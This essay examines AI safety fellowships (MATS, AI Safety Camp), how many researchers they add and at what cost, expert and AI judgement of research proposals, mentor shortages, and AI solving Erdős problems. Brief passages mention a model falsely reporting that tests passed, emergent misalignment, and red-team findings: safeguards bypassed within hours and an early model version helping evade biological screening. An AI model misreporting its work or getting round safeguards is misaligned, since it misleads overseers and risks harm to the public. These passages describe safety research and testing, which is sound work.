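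MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 round, 804 got far enough to apply to particular mentors, and mentors ranked 189 of those. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the applicants (26%) had applied before. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 1,184 completed applications for the sixth programme, in summer 2024, and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. Applications grew by about 37% a year, well below the 80% a year in the forum post about founders.

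Even strong beginners may compete for fellowships with people who have already done research. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes applying to several fellowships after publishing a first-author conference paper and spending a summer internship testing AI systems for weaknesses.

### Eight people out of 101

The research consultancy Arb made the most detailed estimate of how many researchers AI Safety Camp adds. The camp's organisers commissioned the study and paid $10,000 for it from separate funding. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, who wrote it, disclose that Yagudin and Arb's other director, Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and have friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication.

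Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 replies, a response rate of about 10%. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer, so the researchers also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had replied. These camps had all run online, and enough time had passed for people to publish something new.

They then looked for people who first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting the camp project and its follow-ups. They excluded anyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field.

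| Evidence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published after the camp but not before | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| The same, without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| The same, if it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton and Yagudin considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure. They were 70% confident that 5–10% of future participants would become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Holton had expected nearly all participants to be heading for the field already and was surprised to find clear exceptions. The eight include Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen, who went to EleutherAI.

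The estimate is useful, but it assumes that people without research experience would not have entered the field without the camp. A student who applies to an AI safety camp is already interested and might well have found another way in. An experienced researcher might never have changed subject without the camp, but this method leaves that person out. With only eight cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15% through chance alone. The estimate is also weaker because the survey respondent chosen as typical of those who called the camp pivotal was Leech, Arb's own co-founder.

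To get a cost per researcher, they divided the yearly budget by the number of researchers that 100 participants would produce:

| Yearly budget | If 10% become researchers | If 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The study's summary gives the two middle values, $12,000–30,000, but a later comparison uses about $40,000. For scale, one-year grants for people learning to do safety research averaged $53,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that has supported many newcomers.

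These costs combine a success rate from past camps with budgets the organisers had only proposed. They also leave out unpaid work by research leads and the cost of participants' later training. One camp alumnus described going on to EleutherAI's server, an introductory course, two rounds of MATS and then a grant for independent research. Each of those later steps may have cost more than the camp, even if the camp mattered most.

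The camp had money trouble despite its low cost per researcher. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an alumnus argued that it was worth continuing at its price, even though its projects were probably weaker than those at MATS and its participants more junior. The camp survived and was taking applications for new teams in November 2026.

### What is an added researcher worth?

A headcount gives the same weight to a researcher who leaves after a year as to one who stays for thirty. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built a model that counts years of research instead. Its unit is one year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at their most productive. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, the ability of models to resist inputs designed to fool them.

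The simplest example in the model is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who succeed start work when they graduate, two years from now, and continue until the 60th year. Without the programme, they would have worked on something irrelevant to safety.

10 students × 2% × 58 years = 11.6 research years

That is 58 research years per $1 million. The full model adjusts for ability, topic and the chance of leaving AI, and also reduces the value of research by 20% for each year of delay. It gives these results:

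| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Well-funded student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Paying a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
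| Paying a talented research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The student group is the closest in the table to an informal group, and it does well. But the figures are forecasts based on guesses, many of them made quickly, and the Center had not checked its guesses about Atlas with the key organisers. The Center did rate its own summer course, which it had already discontinued, well below the student group.

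Estimates that put AI Safety Camp on the same scale depend heavily on their assumptions. A calculation in the comments on Holton and Yagudin's study assumed that each $30,000 produces a researcher who works for ten years, which gives 333 research years per $1 million. After someone objected, a revised version discounted later years and excluded the half of participants who might become engineers, which reduced the result to about 75. Allowing three years for a newcomer to enter the field would halve that figure. Without any new data about the camp, these changes move it from rivalling undergraduate stipends to roughly matching the PhD student.

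### How many MATS fellows stay?

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, a total of 78%.

The survey doesn't show that 78% of all alumni were in alignment. A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, so about 85 didn't answer. If none of them was in alignment, the true share was:

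46% × 78% ≈ 36%

If all of them were, it was:

(46% × 78%) + 54% ≈ 90%

If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to be in alignment as those who did, the overall share was about 57%. The survey alone can't narrow this down further. It also recorded what people were doing at only one point, between several months and two years after they finished.

By the start of 2026, MATS was reporting 446 fellows over four years. It said about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. These figures appeared in an invitation to apply, which didn't explain how MATS got them. But in a note to the earlier survey, MATS had said it was looking up where each former fellow worked, which is usually public. If the 80% comes from that search, it is much better evidence than the survey, and it would suggest that fellows who hadn't answered the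 survey were doing about as well as those who had.

A separate dataset gives some support to MATS's own figure. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay gathered the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 218 from MATS, and found that a similar share were still in AI safety. But Clay made these judgements quickly and without a formal definition. Clay also has not yet worked out what share stay after one, two or three years, and has no method yet for estimating the counterfactual effect.

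If 80% is right, about 357 former MATS fellows were working in the field, though that may include people MATS was still paying during their extension. That is about a third of the 1,100 people McAleese counted in technical and policy work in 2025. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, thinks the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, which would make the alumni 9–18% of it. On either estimate, MATS has trained a substantial part of the field, but these figures don't show how many of those people would have joined it without MATS.

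### Did MATS convert people or speed them up?

In a reply to Holton and Yagudin, Kidd wrote that much of MATS's effect comes from helping people who might have entered the field anyway become competent much sooner. MATS advises applicants to take an introductory course first and rejects many who are already good engineers or researchers.

If 96 of 120 fellows stay in the field, and a tenth of them would not have come without MATS, then MATS has added about ten researchers. If the other 86 each became useful six months earlier because of MATS, it has also added 43 years of research. A headcount taken five years later would include the ten added researchers but would not measure the 43 years.

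There is some evidence of both effects. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, and 10% said MATS had sped one up by more than six months. These figures are respondents' own guesses about what MATS changed. The 78% also includes people who answered only "possibly", which is weak evidence of an effect, and the most common type of publication was a LessWrong post.

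According to MATS, 123 alumni replied in 2025 to a later survey about what had helped. They mentioned better research or technical skills most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS writes in its summary that alumni named direct skill development less often than networks and credentials, but this is true only if the other three are added together. The distinction between skills and credentials matters because a better CV may only change who gets a job, whereas new skills increase what the field can do.

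The same survey's table of employers is hard to believe. It lists 94% of the 18 respondents from one recent group at AI safety organisations and 100% of them at leading AI companies. Some people may have counted a company's safety team as both, but the table probably can't show how many alumni work at companies.

People inside the field also disagree about whether fellows have become better or worse as MATS has grown. One critic complained that half of recent fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd denied this and pointed to rising technical scores, but agreed that many mentors now care more about whether a fellow can run experiments. MATS (2026) analysed how it selects fellows and found that mentors' average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across four programmes. This is some evidence against a sharp decline, but it doesn't address the critic's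 complaint, because the mentors were rating something else.

### Where the alumni work

AI Safety Camp's organisers, as quoted by Holton and Yagudin, list at least 47 positions that participants went on to hold. Only five were at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and two of those were internships. Most were at nonprofits, small companies and university centres, and 13 were held by founders, including a co-founder of BlueDot. Some people may appear on the list more than once, and alumni may have moved since.

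MATS has closer ties to the companies, which supply many of its mentors. A commenter on MATS's review of its winter 2023–24 programme argued that its emphasis on technical researchers who want to join large AI companies was part of its design. Wanting such a job wasn't enough in 2024, however. MATS followed up 18 of the 36 fellows from that year's extension about five months after it ended:

| Situation after five months | Share of the 18 |
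|---|---|
| Full-time work on AI safety | 61% |
| Some safety-related work | 22% |
| No job or other paid position | 17% |

A third of the fellows were doing independent research and 22% were in doctoral programmes. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned this and succeeded. One person did join such a company, but in a technical job outside safety. Several worried about visas and about living on short grants. So even a selective programme can train more people than there are posts for, and keeping them in the field then depends on funders as much as on training.

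More recent alumni may have done better. cleverhack says that MATS frequently leads to jobs at AI companies, and those companies have grown. In the 2024 survey, one person in 72, or 1.4%, worked on making AI more capable. MATS later named three such alumni, two of them on Anthropic's pretraining team, which trains new models. Clay estimated that 4.5% of fellows across the nine programmes, or about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. MATS's more recent career data show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. The share working on capabilities has risen if these figures are comparable, but they probably measure different things.

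About 63% of the 2024 respondents working in alignment worked or interned for an organisation, and 37% were independent.

### Comparing open programmes with selective ones

It would be easy to read these results as 80% for MATS and 8% for AI Safety Camp. But the 80% includes everyone who stayed in the field, while Holton and Yagudin had already removed people who seemed likely to have joined without the camp. On more similar measures, the two programmes are surprisingly close:

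| Measure | AI Safety Camp | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents working in the field | 17 of 24 (71%), including side projects | 78% of 72 |
| Published something, including forum posts | 67 of 101 tracked (66%), on AI or AI safety | 68% of 72 respondents, on alignment |

MATS fellows probably did better than the camp's participants, because the camp's definitions are looser and its survey had a much lower response rate. That is to be expected, since MATS chose its fellows from a far larger pool and then paid them to do research full-time. The camp's early participants were also a select group. One alumnus said its admission rate was 80% in 2018 because only serious people had heard of AI safety then.

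The cost of adding a researcher through MATS depends almost entirely on the share of fellows who would not have come anyway, which nobody knows. Using $39,000 for a fellow's stipend and computing, and 80% retention, two guesses give:

$39,000 ÷ (80% × 50%) = $97,500

$39,000 ÷ (80% × 10%) = $487,500

Housing, staff and the extension would raise both figures. Both are well above the camp's $12,000–30,000, but a MATS fellow leaves with months of supervised full-time research experience, which many camp participants still need. A fair comparison would include the cost of everything each person did before their first research job.

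MATS could measure its own effect better than most programmes, because it keeps applicants' scores and has a waiting list. In summer 2026 it offered places to 126 people and put another 63 on the waiting list. Researchers could compare the waitlisted people who never got in with the lowest-ranked people who received offers. The groups would be too small after one year, but the waiting lists of two similar rounds might include the roughly 90 people needed to detect a large effect.

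The comparison would be informative because MATS's selection is far from exact. Applicants' materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the programme. Scores on a coding test predicted admission but not mentors' ratings. The test may still be useful, because applicants with low scores rarely got in and mentors couldn't rate those who didn't. Some of the people MATS turned away would probably have done as well as some it admitted, but its summary of 31 analyses doesn't cover what happened to rejected applicants.

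### Do open programmes supply the selective ones?

If a camp or course prepares people for MATS, some of MATS's success is due to it. In Clay's data, only 33 of the 218 MATS fellows (15%) had done another fellowship first. Counting moves in either direction, 13 people went directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA, a short engineering course.

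Introductory courses may send more. Kidd wrote that most MATS applicants at the time came through personal recommendations or had taken AI Safety Fundamentals. That doesn't show that the course made them better candidates. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compared applicants by how many kinds of earlier involvement in AI safety they listed. If one applicant whom mentors had ranked and one whom they hadn't were picked at random, the ranked applicant would have the higher count about 52.5% of the time, with ties split evenly, which is barely better than chance. But every kind of involvement counted equally, so a careful four-month research project added no more than an undemanding course.

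Linda Linsefors, one of AI Safety Camp's organisers, rejects the idea of a pipeline in which people move from open programmes to selective ones. Some participants return to the camp several times, and a research lead one year may join another team the next. Software engineers with jobs and established academics also take part, because they can do it in their spare time. These people would be hard to reach with a full-time fellowship in Berkeley.

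Some people attend more than one programme, which also makes it easy to count the same success twice. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organisers list two Apollo founders and four other Apollo jobs among their alumni's achievements. Both programmes may have been necessary, but adding up the researchers credited to each would overstate the number in the field.

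Open programmes matter most to the people whom selective ones reject. Kidd has pointed out that someone turned down by Harvard or Google can usually go to another good university or company, whereas AI safety is so small that a rejected applicant may have to do a PhD or take an ordinary technology job. Pranjal Garg had been applying for short research jobs in the field, mostly without success, when he began studying what the programmes offered. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, posted on 2 December 2026, he collected the projects listed by MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Pivotal fellowship and sorted them by theme. He treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. His post is itself research on the field by someone its programmes had mostly turned down, but it would not appear in any of their alumni surveys.

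## Which conditions behind the successes in mathematics hold in alignment research?

Garg could analyse the fellowships' projects alone because the lists were public and he needed only an ordinary computer. The open projects in mathematics that drew in outsiders were similarly easy to start on. They suggest five conditions that help:

- The problem has a short statement that a newcomer can understand without reading much else.
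- Other people can check an answer cheaply.
- Several people can divide the work.
- The work needs little equipment and no private access.
- An experienced person maintains the project by answering questions, fixing errors and keeping track of progress.

The Busy Beaver Challenge met all five conditions. A project can succeed with fewer, since Polymath1's participants mostly failed to divide up their main proof and still found it in 37 days. The conditions come from cases that people remember partly because they succeeded, so a project that meets all five could still fail.

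### Three alignment problems

In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines invited proposals for safety research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) includes a theoretical question and an experimental one that make good tests of the five conditions.

The theoretical question is whether any safeguard can survive further training. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can keep training it until it stops refusing. Thinking Machines wants methods that prevent this, and says that impossibility results (theorems that no method can work under certain conditions) would be useful too.

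The experimental question is why training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that language models trained to write insecure code began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Someone could look inside an open model for the changes that cause it.

One conceptual question is when a model counts as deceptive. A model that wrongly reports that its code passed a test may have misread the output or misled the user on purpose. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, point out that detecting deception depends on attributing beliefs and intentions to a model, which is hard to do accurately. Most people would not call a deceptive model aligned, so deciding what "aligned" should mean includes deciding what counts as deception.

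| Condition | Can a safeguard survive further training? | Why does narrow training spread? | When is a model deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, self-contained statement | Not until someone defines the terms | Mostly | Short, but people disagree about the terms |
| Cheap to check | The proof is, the definitions aren't | Partly, because others can rerun it | No |
| Work can be divided | Not until someone has a plan for the proof | Yes | Only the collection of examples |
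| Little equipment or private access | Yes | Yes, for small open models | Yes to argue about it, no to test it on the newest models |
| Experienced maintainer | Rare | Some, mostly in fellowships | Rare |

For the theorem, a mathematician would have to define what counts as a safeguard, how much training an attacker can do and how useful the model must remain. (Usefulness has to be included because a model that can't do anything is easy to make safe.) Thinking Machines leaves these definitions to the applicants. Once someone has written them down, other people can work on the question with pen and paper, and a proof assistant can check the result. An expert would still have to judge whether the definitions fit real neural networks. Several people could each study one type of attack, but nobody will know which pieces are needed for the general proof until someone has a plan for it.

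The experiment is easier to describe, because a researcher can specify the model, the training examples and the test questions on one page. Anyone with the same files can rerun it. If a researcher thinks one internal change causes the harmful answers, someone else can undo that change and see whether the answers improve. Agreeing on when an explanation is complete is harder, as Stephen Casper found when he accepted a solution "with an asterisk". Thinking Machines wants to know which effects are general and which are quirks of one setup, and researchers can easily divide that work by trying different models and training data.

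The question about deception needs no equipment, but it meets few of the other conditions. People can collect hard cases separately, but somebody then has to find a definition that fits them all. An experiment can show that a definition is hard to apply, but not that it is right.

Maintainers are scarce for all three. Neel Nanda stopped recommending his own list after 19 months, and a funder has little reason to update a call for proposals once it has spent the money. A maintainer also has to judge which directions deserve people's time, and experts in alignment disagree about this. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) wished that safety researchers would choose more ambitious problems and complained that jobs and funding discourage it. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work had been worth trying, but that mechanistic interpretability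 was "probably pretty bad" for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. Mathematicians also disagree about which problems are interesting, but whether an Erdős problem has been solved doesn't depend on whether anyone finds it interesting.

### Who can tell a newcomer which project is worth doing?

A newcomer can tell without a mentor that a program crashes or a proof doesn't compile. It is much harder to tell whether a project is worth four months of work, and the TASTE study suggests that neither AI models nor experts can judge this reliably.

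Baig, Joren and Benton started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. They used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 new proposals on similar questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored these from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

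Baig and colleagues then checked how often each researcher preferred the same proposal as the researchers in the other pair. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs of proposals in the final test | 77% |
| Best AI model on the same 92 pairs | 60% |

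Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was clearly better than chance only in the 65 of 353 comparisons (18%) where a researcher was strongly confident after discussing the proposals. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs where a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. So 77% is the experts' estimated accuracy on the clearest cases.

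The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The others scored as low as 41%, and all were close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as the 60%, the model got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right.

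Those 18 pairs are the most relevant to a newcomer, who will often choose between several ideas for the same question. The models seem to have favoured the proposal that answered the question most directly, despite instructions not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs. Someone asking a model to compare project ideas might therefore get better results by leaving out the question that inspired them.

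*TASTE*'s comparison of models with humans is not entirely fair. A reader noted in the comments that the researchers could discuss their judgements while the models could not. One of the study's authors agreed that it would be more accurate to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the test measures agreement with ten people's opinions and can't show whose opinions were right.

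Other studies of AI judges are a little more encouraging. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 research proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The three best AI judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. That sounds as good as a human, but an average of two people is steadier than one person's score. A third expert who was as good as the first two should reach about 0.63:

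0.56 ÷ √((1 + 0.56) / 2) ≈ 0.63

The AI judges were therefore probably slightly worse than another expert would have been. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a best correlation of 0.46 and suggests that AI judges may reproduce typical human scores without consistently distinguishing strong proposals from weak ones.

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to propose experiments based on recent papers, rank them and predict the results. A separate AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, and other models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked choices matched the most valued experiment more often than random picks would have. But Kanke couldn't show that these choices were better than taking the first experiment each model wrote down.

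AI models can help a newcomer look for bugs and earlier papers, but they aren't reliable enough to choose a project. One expert's quick opinion isn't much more reliable, so it is worth asking how confident the expert is. Experts might judge beginners' ideas better than they judged these proposals, because the same AI system wrote and filtered all of them. Spotting a bad idea is probably easier than choosing between two decent ones.

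Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and looked at why the researchers had disagreed. They traced 32% of the disagreements to misreading a proposal, unclear writing or not knowing about earlier work. Two careful beginners could catch some of these mistakes for each other. Another 44% came from different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or from weighing a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. Beginners can discuss these questions too, but even the experts disagreed about them, and beginners have less experience to draw on.

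### Are mentors the bottleneck?

People who run alignment programmes often argue that the field is short of experienced researchers, not newcomers. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Many organisations had too few senior people to supervise beginners, and money didn't solve this because each senior person can supervise only a few people well. So they hired people who needed little supervision, and relied most on references from trusted colleagues.

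This makes it hard to enter the field from an online group, since someone who has worked only with other beginners won't have such a reference. The interviewees also expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. They said experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, whereas beginners often accept it. These are impressions from a small set of interviews. MATS also depends on donations, so it benefits if funders think mentoring is scarce.

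The number of newcomers supports the argument. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of hiring evidence from spring 2026, forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships this year. Ryan Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. Even if some people do more than one fellowship, the programmes are training far more people than the field can hire unless it grows very quickly. Sending more beginners to the same employers would then mostly lead to more rejections.

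Supporters of open entry reply that selection misses good people. Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, received over 700 applications for its first round. Its organisers made room for more participants but still turned away some of the candidates they most wanted, and they acknowledge that their review "can never be perfect". SPAR's *Advice for applying* warns that brilliant applicants may be rejected if their skills don't fit a project. SPAR's most popular project in the autumn 2025 round had 249 applicants.

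Tests remove little of the uncertainty. In MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, applicants whom mentors ranked outscored unranked ones on a test of research judgement in about 63% of random pairs. yeedrag reports that most people with full marks on the MATS coding test still get rejected, while a few with much lower scores get in. Mentors also saw interviews and work samples, so this doesn't prove that they chose badly. But a rejection is weak evidence that someone can't do research.

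*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also reports that many fellowships leave places unfilled, although many accept under 3% of applicants. A shortage of mentors can't explain the unfilled places. Either most applicants aren't ready, or the programmes are failing to recognise those who are.

It is less clear whether peers can replace mentors. Students taught each other Lean at the Xena Project, and Busy Beaver contributors checked each other's programs, but in both cases software detected their mistakes. Alignment groups can get similar help with proofs and code, but not with deciding what an experiment means.

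Some applicants have decided not to wait for a place. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, written by someone who had spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, advises people who can motivate themselves and have savings to find something that needs doing and start. One reply argued that training people faster wouldn't help because there isn't enough money for senior jobs.

Funders describe the problem differently. Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that it had too few staff to assess technical safety grants, but had also found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, thinks perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. If so, there may still be too few people who can judge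 projects, even with plenty of money. That money is also uncertain, and Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to it if the value of leading AI companies collapsed.

Both sides seem partly right, since the number of mentors limits how many people can train for research jobs, and selection rejects people who could contribute. Open entry helps most with contributions that take little expert time to check, such as formal proofs or repeats of published experiments on other models. An open call for essays on deception would send hundreds of submissions to the same few senior researchers, who would then have less time to mentor.

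Organisations could also get more from those researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that good research managers, who are especially hard to find, don't have to be great researchers. Bella Subbotovskaya similarly ran the Jewish People's University but left the lectures to others. Rejections could also be more useful if they directed people to other ways of learning, as the template letters in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (updated in September 2026) do.

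### What outsiders can study in 2026

An outsider with an ordinary computer can read papers, prove theorems and study the inner workings of very small models. Anyone can pay to question a commercial model and record how it behaves. Retraining larger open models costs more. The 93 proposals behind TASTE were designed for one or two researchers working for four months, with a computing budget of up to $15,000 a month, or $60,000 in total.

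Grants can cover much of this. Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training open-weight models, and MATS pays for its fellows' computing. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered funding, computing and office space, but gave priority to people who would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin, which would have put a volunteer with a day job in another city at a disadvantage.

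Even with funding, an outsider usually can't examine the leading commercial models' weights, their training data or the systems that monitor them in use. Teichman concludes in a report for MATS that work on safeguards for released products "cannot be studied outside frontier labs". Engineers there have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions, and they need the company's own systems to check whether they have succeeded.

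Companies do give some outside organisations access to unreleased models. OpenAI gave SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, access to GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks before its public release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several versions, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. An early version with some of its safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all such requests. Outsiders can therefore improve a model before release, but only if the company gives them access.

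Even a government body may not get all the access it needs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a way around all of GPT-5.5's safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version.

A volunteer group has far less influence than the institute. If its members find out why training a small open model on a narrow task also changes how the model behaves on other tasks, they can publish the explanation, and other outsiders can test it on larger open models. But they would need a company's help to look for the same internal changes in that company's newest model.

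## Can problem lists still train newcomers when AI solves the problems?

Volunteers can work on problems about small open models because they can run the experiments at home and other people can check the results. AI agents do well on such problems for much the same reasons. During 2026, AI companies began solving listed mathematics problems by the hundred. This helps anyone who wants the answers, but it is more worrying for people who hoped to learn research by working on the problems themselves.

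### From one conjecture to 372 results

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture with a counterexample, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the question. Quanta Magazine calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The result also gave mathematicians more to do. They improved it within weeks, and a group of four, including Thomas Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

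That month a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the nine were formal statements covering seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of the seven.

Larger results followed over the summer. In July, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known question in algebra. OpenAI published ten more results on 1 August, and in September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the Navier–Stokes solution took about 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars.

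A month later the work was far cheaper. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. With the percentages in Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the release breaks down roughly like this:

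| | Problems | Share of those tried |
|---|---|---|
| Tried | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Published result | 372 | 9% |
| Solved in full | about 234 | 6% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 4% |

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December. That is more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025, when the most in any year was four. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved early on had been obscure, but these were the problems mathematicians wrote about most. The models were not mainly finding counterexamples to false conjectures, either. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of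 AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

### The hardest problems on Bloom's list

Bloom used to object when people treated his website as a test of AI, because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. In August 2026 he made a better test, FrontierMath Erdős, for the research organisation Epoch AI. He chose the 68 most difficult and interesting conjectures from the 652 problems still open, and included only those whose solution would be worthy of a high-level journal if a person produced it.

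Each AI model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. A program then checks that the result proves or disproves exactly the original statement and assumes nothing extra.

In the first round, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% (two of the 68), and the other four models scored zero. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean, especially if it first has to prove standard results that mathlib lacks.

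By 29 October, 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's October release. The 25% includes solutions by anyone, using any method and budget, so it isn't comparable with the 3%. It is still remarkable, given that Bloom had chosen the problems for their difficulty less than three months earlier. He estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

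The full website still had 652 open problems in early August, along with 565 solved ones, and the balance had barely changed by October. But hobbyists and companies have run AI models over most of the list, some of it several times, so the models have probably already failed a number of times on any problem that is still open. This makes the list harder for beginners, though the totals don't show it. In 2025 a newcomer could hope to find a neglected question with a short answer, and those are the questions the models solved first.

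### Who stopped and who carried on

Noga Alon of Princeton has stopped trying to solve Erdős problems. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. Terence Tao has stepped away from the Erdős community to focus on work.

Wouter van Doorn, one of the site's most active hobbyists, says AI has made him more productive. He gives it most of the credit for many of his recent papers and thinks the models are better at mathematics than he is. He works through a model's idea until he understands it, then simplifies and generalises it. He says his proofs are easier to read than the model's. He compares himself to someone who plays the piano for pleasure and wouldn't hire a machine to play instead.

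All three spoke or acted before the October release, and three people can't represent a community. But their reactions suggest how a site could produce more results while becoming a worse place to learn. In 2025 van Doorn could still test an argument on Tao. If experts lose interest in the problems, a newcomer who posts a proof may have only an AI model to discuss it with. Some experts are also changing jobs. Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in July and announced the same day that he was leaving academia for OpenAI.

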